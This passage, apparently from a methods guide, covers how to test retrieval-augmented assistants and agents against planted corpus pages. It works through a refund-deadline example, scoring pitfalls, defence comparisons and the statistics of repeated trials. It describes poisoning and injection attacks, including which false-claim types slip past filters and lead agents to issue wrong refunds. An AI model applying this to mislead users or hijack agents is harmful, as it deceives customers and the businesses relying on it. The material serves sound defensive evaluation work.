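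Some published measures cannot detect introduced failures. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports a bypass rate, the share of attacks that still work with a defence on, and calculates it only for questions on which the attack had worked without one. By that measure, 40 of the 60 HotpotQA attacks got through TrustRAG, so the defence seems to stop a third of them. The measure omits the 20 introduced answers because they were on questions where the attack had failed without the defence.

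Much of the literature also omits clean runs with the defence on. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning, and 12 gave no false-positive rate for the setting the defence would use in practice. A filter that blocks half of the shop's genuine pages could look excellent in such an evaluation.

Changing the number of planted passages can reverse the verdict on a defense. With five per question, TrustRAG reduced HotpotQA target answers from 96 to 32, preventing 65 and introducing one. It could have introduced at most four, since only four answers were free of the target to begin with. By contrast, a detector that looks for unusual gaps between retrieval scores caught 59 of the 60 target answers with one planted passage and none of the 96 with five. With five, the context contained no genuine passages, so the planted ones presumably had nothing to stand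 out from.

A bug in the test program also nearly changed the results. An early version saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final responses, which gave HotpotQA counts of 23 with one planted passage and 26 with five. Those counts would have made KeywordAgg look like a strong defence. Dahal and Xiong recovered the full text from their logs without rerunning the model, and the counts rose to 60 and 91.

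### Answers that mention the target only to reject it

String matching gives an even score of 20 prevented and 20 introduced. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the 16 confirmed preventions, the model endorsed the attacker's answer only without the defence. In the 14 unconfirmed introductions, the model with the defence mentioned the attacker's claim while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG's answers tend to be long explanations, which leave more room to mention a rejected claim.

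After the audit, the net effect changes from zero to a reduction of 10. This may be an underestimate, because the audit covered only the pairs whose string label had changed. For another 40 questions, the answers contained the target both with and without the defence, and some of the defended answers may also have rejected it. When a language-model judge scored every answer for endorsement, the reduction was 24.

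| Defence, one planted passage | HotpotQA, string | HotpotQA, endorsed | Natural Questions, string | Natural Questions, endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Warning in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On Natural Questions, KeywordAgg is slightly ahead of TrustRAG when answers are scored by string matching, but TrustRAG is well ahead when they are scored by the judge. Under both scoring methods, the warning increased the number of target answers on both datasets. A shop that added such a warning to its prompt without testing it could have made its assistant easier to mislead.

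Fewer endorsements do not prove that customers get better answers. An assistant that replies "the sources disagree about the deadline" endorses nothing false, but it doesn't tell the customer when to send the shoes back. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge could not decide whether the answer was correct in 147 cases with TrustRAG, compared with 80 without a defence.

A stricter string rule corrects some of these errors but introduces others. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) counts a success only if the reply contains the target and does not contain the correct answer. This rule correctly counts "One page mentions 90 days, but our policy allows 30 days" as a failure. It also counts "The limit used to be 30 days but is now 90 days" as a failure, even though that reply gives the customer the false deadline. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes this problem and a second one, in which the target contains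 the correct answer. If the planted page said "130 days", the rule would count every successful attack as a failure because "130 days" contains the string "30 days".

How testers score ambiguous answers can change the reported success rate considerably. In *Rag 'n Roll*, most attacks succeeded about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if ambiguous answers counted as successes.

Judges also make errors. Lu and colleagues compared a judge with the majority vote of three researchers on 300 attacks, and the two agreed on 285. The judge that Dahal and Xiong used gave a definite verdict on 69 of 95 answers and agreed with people on 64 of them. It marked the other 26 "uncertain", and counting those as disagreements lowers its agreement to 64 of 95. Their sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the lower figure does not mean that their judge was worse than Lu and colleagues' judge. A report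 should give the number of uncertain verdicts, since 26 undecided answers could easily exceed the difference between two defences.

### Varying only the planted claim

The controls so far compare a planted page with no page or a harmless one. Another design varies only what the planted text claims. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in 90 cases where an AI agent does a routine task and one of the sources it must read contains planted text. Within each case, the task, the source, the position of the text and the harmful outcome stay the same. The researchers also ran every case with nothing planted.

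In one case, the agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The order record allows a refund of $899.99, and the buyer submits evidence to support a refund of $1,074.99. In one version of the evidence, the buyer only asks for the larger amount. In others, the buyer misstates the refund policy, the meaning of the figure in the record or the amount already approved. Everything else is the same, so any difference in success between versions must come from the text or from chance. Each kind of claim has up to three independently written texts, which reduces the influence of any particular wording.

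The kind of claim mattered, especially for defences. A defence that detects and removes suspicious text reduced the success of plain requests to 2.4%, but false claims about the current state of affairs still succeeded in 12.1% of runs, so a tester who planted only plain requests would have overrated it. Another defence, which restricts the tools an agent may use, barely helped. Attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time with it and 17.0% with no defence, because issuing a refund is part of the agent's job and only the amount was wrong.

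The design also avoids most of the problems with string matching. In 52 of the 90 cases, the harmful outcome is a value that a program can read from the log of the agent's actions. If the agent refunds $899.99 but mentions the buyer's larger claim in its explanation, the attack counts as failed. The design has no matching condition with harmless text, so it cannot show how much the mere presence of extra text affects the agent's work.

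### One answer per condition

All these comparisons assume that the changed condition caused any change in the answer. Dahal and Xiong generated one answer per question in each condition. They used the same decoding policy throughout, but they do not report the temperature or any repeated generations. If the temperature was above zero, some of the 20 prevented and 20 introduced answers could be due to generation variation.

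Let $u_i$ be the chance that question $i$ gets the target answer without the defence, and $v_i$ the chance with it. If the runs are independent, the expected shares are

$$\text{prevented} = \overline{u_i(1 - v_i)}, \qquad \text{introduced} = \overline{(1 - u_i)\,v_i}$$

where the bar means the average over all questions. The difference between them is the average of $u_i - v_i$. Chance therefore inflates both counts but does not bias $N$.

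The inflation can be large. If the defence did nothing and every question had a 60% chance of producing the target answer, 100 questions would give 24 preventions and 24 introductions on average. If the chances varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the averages would be 20 and 20, matching the reported result. The human audit does not rule this out, because it checked what each answer meant, not whether the model would give it again.

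There is some evidence that chance played a smaller part than the calculation assumes. Compared with the same undefended answers, the warning in the prompt prevented only 7 target answers. If those answers had been as unstable as assumed, more of them would probably have changed. At temperature zero, little of the variation would remain, although server load can still occasionally change an answer.

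This problem affects the removal test less. Suppose the planted passage has no effect and the model gives the target answer with probability $b$ in every condition. The test then wrongly labels a question injection-dependent if the answer is absent from the clean run, present after planting and absent again after removal. This happens with probability $b(1-b)^2$, which is at most 4/27, or about 15%. With one planted passage, Dahal and Xiong found 45 and 60 injection-dependent questions out of 100, far more than chance would explain.

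Running the undefended condition twice on the same saved contexts is the check that needs the fewest generator calls. If 12 target answers disappear and 12 others appear between two identical runs, a defence that appears to prevent 15 and introduce 15 has not clearly had an effect. Repeating each condition twenty times gives a rate for every question. A drop from 14 target answers in 20 runs to 3 in 20 is credible evidence of prevention, while a drop from 11 to 9 is not. Twenty repeats of 100 questions under four conditions take 8,000 generator calls.

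Zhang and colleagues ran their agents at temperature zero, once for each planted text. Each wording they used is a different attack, so the several wordings don't count as repeated runs.

The planted page may also displace the rule page in only some searches. The tester should therefore save contexts from several fresh searches of both the clean and the planted corpus, and run the removal and twin tests on each.

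## How many trials to run, and how to divide the variance

Suppose the tester runs ten fresh searches for the refund question, saves each context and has the generator answer from it twenty times. The 200 replies are not independent trials, because each group of twenty shares a context. If a search misses the planted page, the generator writes all twenty replies from that context without seeing the page. Extra searches and extra answers therefore improve the result by different amounts.

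### Variance between and within contexts

For one query, let $R$ now be the number of fresh retrievals and $G$ the number of answers from each context. $Y$ is 1 if a reply gives the target answer and 0 if it does not. For a context $C$, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C]$ is the chance of the target answer from that context. The law of total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid C)]$$

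The between-context variance, $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C])$, measures how much the chance of success changes from one retrieval to the next. The within-context variance, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid C)]$, is the randomness that remains when the context is fixed.

Suppose that 40% of retrievals have exposure, perhaps because a model words the search query differently each time. The reply says "90 days" 75% of the time with exposure and 5% of the time without it. Then:

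- the success rate is $0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.33$
- the between-context variance is $0.4 \times 0.6 \times (0.75 - 0.05)^2 = 0.1176$
- the within-context variance is $0.4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.6 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.1035$

The two variances add up to 0.2211, which equals $0.33 \times 0.67$, the variance of a single yes-or-no trial with a 33% chance of success. Retrieval accounts for 53% of the total.

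The standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1176}{R} + \frac{0.1035}{RG}}$$

With $R = 10$ and $G = 20$ this is about 0.111, or 11 percentage points. Two hundred independent trials would have given 0.033. Generating more answers from the same ten contexts could never bring the error below 0.108. This is how the standard error changes when the tester divides 200 answers in other ways:

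| Retrievals | Answers per context | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.344 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.111 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.080 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.041 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.033 |

The share of the variance that lies between contexts, here 0.53, is the intraclass correlation $\rho$. Treating all the replies as independent understates the variance of the result by a factor of $1 + (G-1)\rho$, where $G$ is the number of replies per context. With 20 replies per context, the factor is 11.1, so the 200 replies give about as much information as 18 independent trials.

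Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this effect for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem and prompt. Each problem corresponds to a context in the refund test. The median intraclass correlation was 0.744. Intervals that pooled all the runs were too narrow for estimating performance on new problems, by a median factor of 2.05. For the same 99 problems, they were about twice as wide as they should have been, because they counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as chance variation.

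The right interval therefore depends on what the tester wants to estimate, a distinction NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* also draws. The standard error is 0.023 for the success rate in the ten saved contexts, where only the within-context variance matters, and 0.111 for the success rate when the next customer triggers a new search.

### Estimating the two variances

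A tester doesn't know the true chances and has to estimate both variances from the replies. Suppose the ten contexts give these results:

| Contexts | Target answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Four with the planted page | 14, 15, 15, 16 |
| Six without it | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |

The total is 66 out of 200, or 33%. Let $\hat p_r$ be the share of target answers in context $r$. The estimated within-context variance is

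$$W = \frac{G}{G-1} \cdot \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \hat p_r (1 - \hat p_r) = 0.108$$

The ten shares have a sample variance $S^2$ of 0.132. Part of this is noise, because each share comes from only twenty answers. The between-context estimate subtracts that part:

$$S^2 - \frac{W}{G} = 0.132 - \frac{0.108}{20} = 0.126$$

The subtraction is small here but can change the conclusion when there are few answers per context. Suppose every context had the same 33% chance and the tester generated two answers from each. The shares would still have a variance of 0.111, nearly as much as the real retrieval variation in the example. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) tested a correction of this kind on a mathematics benchmark with five answers per question. Without the correction, estimates of how much the gap between two models varied from question to question were off by about 70%,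 even with 2,000 questions.

If the contexts hardly differ, the estimated variance between contexts can be negative. The tester should then report that the test found no variation between contexts, which is weaker than showing that none exists.

This calculation needs at least two answers per context. With two, the within-context variance is half the share of contexts whose answers disagree. In the example, the answers would disagree in about 21% of contexts. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of which sources AI search tools cite, used the same idea and generated answers for 30 groups of test cases a second time. One measured effect fell from 6.7 percentage points to 3.3. Randomness in generation accounted for about 45% of the variance that a study with one answer per case would have.

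With only one answer per context, the tester cannot separate retrieval variance from generation variance using the replies alone. A mix of contexts with success rates of 75% and 5% can produce the same proportion of successes as a uniform rate of 33%. The exposure log still helps, because the tester can compare the success rate with and without the planted page. This comparison doesn't account for other differences between contexts, such as whether the 30-day rule was also present.

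### What counts as a repetition

Each part of the system that the tester runs afresh widens the conclusion that the test supports:

| What the tester repeats | What the result covers |
|---|---|
| The answer, from a saved context | That context only |
| The search and the answer, on one index | This question while that index is in use |
| The index build, the search and the answer | This question from one nightly rebuild to the next |
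| All of these, for many questions | The range of questions that the tester sampled |

Testing on a single index build can limit precision as much as testing on a single context. Suppose the search finds the planted page 80% of the time after half of the nightly rebuilds, and never finds it after the other half. Exposure still averages 40%, but the success rate is 61% on some days and 5% on others. A test on one build therefore has a standard error of at least 28 points, even with a thousand searches.

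Repeating a step adds information only if its result can vary, and the results of Eric's word-matching retriever could not. *Same Agent, Different Answers*, a 2026 audit of how changing the corpus affects a RAG system's answers, checked for such variation before generating any answers. In one test, it ran 1,200 searches twice, with separate empty caches, and every pair returned the same passages in the same order. It then generated two answers from each saved set of passages. In a system like that, a tester learns nothing from repeating searches on the same index and should use the budget to generate more answers and rebuild the index.

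Identical replies are harder to interpret because they may come from a cache. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six models 200 times each for six random numbers from 1 to 49. One model gave the same six numbers in 101 of its 200 answers. The model may favour those numbers, but Żatuchin did not verify that the calls had bypassed the providers' caches. Twenty identical refund replies could likewise be twenty separate generations or one generation and nineteen cached copies.

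The choice of questions also matters. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that results for small communities were considerably less reproducible than those for large ones. A tester who tried only the shop's most common questions could therefore overestimate how stable its results are.

### At least one success in ten tries

Suppose ten customers ask the refund question, and each question triggers a fresh search. The chance that at least one of them reads "90 days" is

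$$1 - 0.67^{10} \approx 98\%$$

If a cache gives all ten customers the context from a single search, the chance is

$$0.4\,(1 - 0.25^{10}) + 0.6\,(1 - 0.95^{10}) \approx 64\%$$

In both cases, an average of 3.3 of the ten customers get the false deadline. But when they share one search, usually either most of them get it or hardly any do. So a tester who replays one saved context ten times and never sees the false deadline has not shown that ten customers would be safe.

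The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes attacks that tried to make an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, such as sending a security code to a stranger. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

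If every attack had an independent 57% chance of working on each attempt, practically all of them would have worked at least once in 25 attempts. Only 80% did, which suggests that their chances were very unequal. An attack that works one time in ten has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, so most of the attacks that never worked must have had a much smaller chance than one in ten.

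Retrieval can be just as uneven. Gupta ran 739 questions ten times each through a deployed system in which an agent controls the search. The search found the right page in 61.5% of runs overall. It found the page every time for 50.9% of questions, never for 30.6%, and some of the time for 18.5%. If every question had the same independent chance of success on each run, fewer than 1% would have succeeded every time and almost none would have failed every time. Retrieval of a planted page could follow the same pattern, and an average over questions would hide which ones always bring it up.

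Real attackers may try far more than 25 times. In a public competition whose results NIST helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. Even an attack that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

### What zero successes rule out

If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

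$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose another wording of the planted page fails in all 60 end-to-end runs. The upper bound on its success rate is about 5%. But if the log records exposure in only 12 of those runs, the upper bound on the follow rate is about 22%. The 5% bound applies to the system as it is now. If a small edit brought the page into every context, the attack could work one time in five, and these data would not rule that out.

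The tester needs 59 exposed runs without a successful attack to bring the bound on the follow rate below 5%. At 20% exposure, that takes about 295 end-to-end runs. Generating five answers from each of the 12 exposed contexts takes much less computation, but the resulting 60 answers are not 60 independent exposures. If the attack works reliably in one exposed context out of ten, perhaps because the rule page is missing there, there is a 28% chance that none of the 12 contexts is such a case, and generating more answers from them would not reveal the problem.

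Testers can also use the bound to plan how many trials to run. To show that a rate is below 1%, they need 299 independent trials without a success.

### Confidence intervals

For independent trials, the Wilson interval is a good default. With $x$ successes in $n$ trials, $\hat p = x/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

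The more familiar interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, shrinks to a single point when there are no successes, which wrongly suggests certainty. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 60 is 0% to 6.0%. Its upper end is higher than the 4.9% from the zero-success formula because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on that side, while the formula allows 5%.

In one of the saved contexts with the planted page, the generator gave the target answer 15 times out of 20. The 95% confidence interval for that context alone is 53% to 89%, so even its lower end would just clear the 50% reproducibility that OpenAI's bug bounty requires. But the end-to-end rate in the example is 33%, so the same attack would miss the threshold if reproducing it meant running the search again.

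The tester should not put all 200 replies from the ten contexts into the Wilson formula. These are the intervals that different methods give for the 66 successes:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wilson, as if all 200 replies were independent | 27% to 40% |
| Resampling the ten contexts | about 12% to 55% |
| $t$ interval from the ten shares | 7% to 59% |

The bootstrap draws ten contexts at random, with replacement, from the ten in the test. Each context keeps its twenty answers. The tester computes the success rate, repeats the draw thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With so few contexts, this range tends to be too narrow. The $t$ interval multiplies the standard error of the ten shares, 0.115, by 2.26 instead of 1.96 to allow for the small sample. It is safer, but it is still approximate because the shares fall into two clusters.

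If the test covers many questions, the tester should resample whole questions with all their searches and answers. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) did this when ranking eight models by the consistency of their output, scoring every model on the same resampled prompts. The last model kept its place in 99% of the resamples, the top two in 68% each, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. A ranking of refund defences based on a few dozen questions could likewise identify the worst defence reliably but not the best.

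### Comparing two systems on the same contexts

A tester often wants to know whether a change to the system reduces the success rate. Suppose 100 questions each get one run without a filter and one with it. What matters is the number of questions whose result changed. If $n_{10}$ questions gave the target answer only without the filter and $n_{01}$ only with it, McNemar's test calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{10} - n_{01}| - 1)^2}{n_{10} + n_{01}}$$

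A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than about 5% of the time if the filter had no net effect. With 15 changes in one direction and 5 in the other, the value is 4.05, which is modest evidence that the filter helps. For the 20 prevented and 20 introduced answers that Dahal and Xiong counted by string matching, it is 0.025, which is no evidence of a net effect. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, so ten contexts with twenty answers each provide ten differences to analyse rather than 200 pairs.

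Comparing both versions on the same contexts can make a test far more precise. Suppose a new prompt lowers the success rate with exposure from 75% to 60% and leaves the 5% unchanged. The overall rate falls from 33% to 27%. This is the standard error of that six-point difference, using ten contexts for each version:

| Design | 20 answers per context | 100 answers per context |
|---|---|---|
| Separate searches for each version | 14.2 points | 13.9 points |
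| The same saved contexts for both | 4.1 points | 2.8 points |

If each version runs its own searches, one may get six exposed contexts and the other three, and generating more answers per context cannot correct for that. Giving both versions the same contexts removes most of this difference. The remaining error comes mainly from generation, so extra answers become worthwhile.

Wang found the same pattern across more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the noise from generating different answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers helped considerably. With unpaired single answers on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowered it to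 between 2 and 4.

This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's interval by only 14%. But they estimated one model's score at a time, so differences in difficulty between problems remained in the result. They also used a temperature of 0.3, at which about 80% of problems had the same pass/fail result in all five runs. Wang reports that generation noise outweighs question noise more often at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.

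*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which generated eight responses to each of 200 prompts, notes that more responses per prompt reduce the generation noise but not the variation across prompts. If a defence works only on some contexts, the paired difference also varies between contexts, and only more contexts can average out that variation.

### Where published tests found the variance

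Published figures vary too much to support a standard number of runs. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) studied how many brands AI models name when users ask for recommendations. With five runs of each of 250 different questions, reliability was 0.96, meaning 96% of the variance in the averages reflected lasting differences. For five wordings of a single question, reliability was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52.

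An earlier version of *The Dice Roll Method* recommended fixed numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew them after discovering that the figures came from synthetic data, which the analysis program had substituted for the real answers. The revised rule is to run a pilot test, then set the number of runs to four times the within-group variance divided by the between-group variance, which gives a reliability of 0.80. For the refund example this is 3.5, so four answers per context would be enough to tell contexts that favor the attack from those that don't. Estimating the average success rate would also require many contexts.

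Żatuchin also revised *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026), which analysed 12,933 answers about brands from three providers, including the AI search service Perplexity. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance in an automated sentiment score, but only 5.1% once Żatuchin removed the English answers. Language, brand, provider and prompt left 69.3% of the original variance unexplained. Żatuchin cautions that this residual is not pure repeat noise, because it includes interactions between those factors. Żatuchin has also dropped the earlier advice on dividing a budget. Repeating the whole call to a search service would in any case mix retrieval variation with generation variation.

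Gupta's figures come closer to separating retrieval variation from generation variation. Of the pairs of runs whose answers differed, 43.9% first diverged in the search and 18.0% only in the generated text. These shares are not variance components, because a pair with different searches counts towards retrieval even if the generator would have given different answers from the same context. *TaxoBench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, ran every model three times. The scores varied very little when the input was fixed but more when the agents did their own searching.

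In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran search-enabled models up to 64 times per question. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. They show that, for a fixed total number of runs, the average is more precise with more questions and fewer runs of each. For example, if the variance between questions is five times the variance within them, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions forty times each. However, their basic confidence interval formula treats all runs as independent, so it would give the misleading 0.033 in the refund example.

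The scoring method can contribute more variance than either the search or the generator. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a safety benchmark judged by language models and found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Using three judges and three prompt wordings, without repeats, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five wordings with eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. If the refund test's judge wrongly counts replies that mention 90 days only to reject it, running more searches or generating more answers will not correct the error.

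### Dividing a fixed budget

If a fresh search takes few resources compared with generating an answer, one answer per search gives the most precise estimate of what customers see. To estimate the example's success rate to within 10 percentage points, the tester needs about 85 searches with one answer each. With twenty answers per search, the same precision takes 48 searches and 960 answers.

A small pilot with two or three answers per context is still worthwhile, because one answer per context is not enough to separate retrieval variance from generation variance. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems predicted the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

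More answers per context make sense when each new context is expensive. If a fresh context costs $c_R$ and an answer costs $c_G$, the best number of answers, from the formula that Zhou and colleagues give for programming problems, is

$$G^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{within-context variance}}{\text{between-context variance}} \cdot \frac{c_R}{c_G}}$$

Suppose that every context requires an index rebuild costing as much as 100 answers, and that the variances are the same as in the example. Then $G^*$ is about 9. With a budget worth 2,000 answers, the options are:

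| Answers per context | Contexts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.108 |
| 9 | 18 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.109 |

The error barely changes between 9 and 20 answers, so a rough estimate of the variances is good enough.

When comparing two versions on the same saved contexts, the tester should use the variances of the paired difference in this formula. This comparison usually requires more answers per context than estimating a single rate does. If every search in the pilot returns identical contexts, the tester should use the rest of the budget for that index to generate answers.

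The tester can also run many searches, say 1,000, without calling the generator, to measure how often the planted page reaches the context. The tester then picks 100 contexts with the page and 100 without it, generates one answer from each, and weights the two success rates by how often each kind of context occurred in the searches. In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.024, compared with 0.033 for 200 ordinary end-to-end runs, which generate the same number of answers. This method works best when the page rarely reaches the context.

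## From a suspicious answer to a verdict

An investigation often starts with one odd reply and no test plan. On Monday evening, with the planted page in the corpus, the refund assistant answers "90 days". On Tuesday morning the tester asks the same question five more times and gets "30 days" every time. (All the counts for this case are invented.)

After five failures, the attack could still work up to 45% of the time if the retries were independent. Monday's reply should not count towards the rate, because the tester would not be investigating if it had been "30 days".

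### The order of the tests

| Step | Test | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save the logs, prompts and cache entries | Any later step may overwrite them |
| 2 | Look for the planted text in the saved prompt | It needs no new run |
| 3 | Check the corpus version, index readiness and cache hits | A state fault would spoil every run that follows |
| 4 | Replay the saved context | It takes a few generator calls and no search |
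| 5 | Run fresh retrievals | They show how often customers would get the answer |
| 6 | Run the clean baseline | It needs a second corpus and as many runs as step 5 |

The tester should finish the first step before retrying anything, because one retry can replace a cache entry and a nightly job can replace the index.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar way to use logs to sort ordinary wrong answers by cause. The rule attributes an error to the search if the context lacked the necessary information, and to the generator if the context had the information but does not support the reply. Otherwise, a person checks the reference answer and the scoring. Of 600 simulated errors with known causes, the rule attributed 306 to the search and 260 to the generator, left 34 undetermined, and matched the true cause in 91%. Real errors are probably less clear-cut,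 and the rule has no category for an old cached answer.

*Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for repairing agents that search, also diagnoses in a strict order. It first checks whether the answer is correct but in the wrong format, and only later looks for search errors. The tester should likewise begin by reading the whole reply, because a reply that mentions 90 days may be rejecting that figure.

Monday's reply does give 90 days as the deadline, and the planted page is fifth and last in the saved prompt's context. If the planted text had been missing from the prompt, the tester could have skipped the replay and gone straight from the state checks to the clean baseline.

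The manifests for the two days match and the sentinel check passes, but the cache log shows that the retries did not use Monday's search results. The assistant keeps results for 12 hours, so Monday's had expired by Tuesday morning. The first retry ran a new search, for which a language model worded the query differently. That search ranked the genuine 30-day page fifth and the planted page sixth. The other four retries reused its results, so all five failures came from one new search.

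### The exchange test

In an exchange test, the tester runs the same generator many times with the context from the successful run and many times with the context from a failed run, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The generator answers "90 days" in 31 of 50 runs with Monday's context and in none with Tuesday's.

Other results would have pointed elsewhere:

| "90 days" from the successful run's context | "90 days" from the failed run's context | Likely explanation |
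|---|---|---|
| 31 of 50 | 0 of 50 | The search decided the outcome |
| 8 of 50 | 9 of 50 | Chance in the generator decided it |
| 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | The first reply was a rare event, came from a cache, or came from a model that has since changed |
| 45 of 50 | 44 of 50 | The retries did not use this generator and context, perhaps because a cache supplied the replies |

In the last row, five fresh generations from the failed run's context would all avoid "90 days" only about once in 40,000 tries.

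The exchange shows that the context mattered, but not which page made the difference. Monday's context had the planted page in place of Tuesday's 30-day page, so the missing 30-day rule could also explain the result. The tester deletes the planted page from Monday's context, without replacing it, and gets "90 days" in 3 of 50 answers. The planted page therefore caused most of the effect.

The test is harder to apply to an agent that searches several times. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) put a known fault into one search, let the agent continue, and then tested several ways of finding the faulty step. One method was to pick the earliest search whose results contained too little of the answer. In one experiment, this method picked the first search in 96% of failures, wherever the fault was.

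In another experiment, the fault was a wrong fact in otherwise relevant documents. In 51 failed runs, this fault was in the second search. Repairing one search at a time, with the others held fixed, identified the faulty search in 59% of these runs. A language model that read the log identified it in 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. Repairing a search and then letting the agent redo all the later ones identified it in only 14%, probably because repairing the first search also made the agent redo the second, which removed the fault and made the first search appear faulty. The tester should therefore swap the results of one search and keep the rest fixed. Even then, the test may identify the wrong search, and all these methods had the advantage of access to the correct reply.

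### Fresh searches and the clean baseline

The tester now turns the caches off and runs 200 end-to-end trials on the planted corpus, mixed with 200 on a clean copy in case the hosted generator changes midway.

| | Planted corpus | Clean corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200 | 200 |
| Planted page in the context | 24 | 0 |
| Replies that give "90 days" | 15 | 1 |
| Of those, with the page in the context | 14 | 0 |

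The attack works in 7.5% of runs, with a 95% interval of 4.6% to 12.0%. A gap as large as 15 to 1 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

The planted page reaches the context in 12% of searches, so the single search shared by all five of Tuesday's retries had an 88% chance of missing it. Five "30 days" replies were therefore the likely result, even though the attack works.

### Verdicts and repairs

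| Verdict | Evidence it needs | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed exploit, with a rate | Frequent exposure in fresh searches, and a success rate clearly above the clean baseline | Remove the page, control who can add pages, and change how the generator handles conflicting ones |
| Exploit limited by retrieval | The same gap above the baseline, with a high follow rate but rare exposure | The same, without relying on the page's low rank |
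| Answer that occurs without the document | A similar rate on the clean corpus | Correct the genuine pages, the prompt or the model |
| State fault | A log entry showing an old copy, an unready index or the wrong version, and a different result once someone corrects it | Clear the copy or fix the update process, then repeat the test |
| Unresolved | Missing logs, too few trials, or a gap that chance could explain | Keep the saved contexts, state the upper bound and schedule more runs |

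The refund case is an exploit limited by retrieval. No fixed exposure rate separates this verdict from a confirmed exploit, so the report should give the numbers along with the label. Adjusting the search until the planted page drops to tenth place would keep this page from reaching the generator, but an attacker could reword it, and the generator would still follow it more than half the time when it was retrieved.

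A state fault can coexist with an exploit. If the shop deletes the page and an old chunk in the index still leads the generator to answer "90 days", clearing the index fixes the fault but leaves the generator as easy to mislead as before.

### When the answer will not come back

If Monday's logs were gone and the tester had only the five failures, it would be wrong to close the case as safe. An attacker who plants a page gets another attempt each time a customer asks the question. At 10,000 refund questions a month, a 7.5% success rate would mislead 750 customers, and even a 0.1% rate would mislead ten. Whatever brought the page into Monday's context, such as an unusual wording of the query, can happen again. The retries also tested only one version of the page, which the attacker can keep editing.

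The people who receive such reports reasonably object that the behaviour can be hard to reproduce. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from late 2024, describes staff who try to reproduce a report and fail. They cannot know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour happens once in a hundred tries and they need to keep trying. Even a clear video of the behaviour is sometimes not enough.

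Investigating every claim takes time, as maintainers of ordinary software have found. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer tool cURL, told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% have been since 2025, and each report now takes longer to check. He ended the project's bounty in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on 1 October because automated submissions were increasing and the vast majority were invalid.

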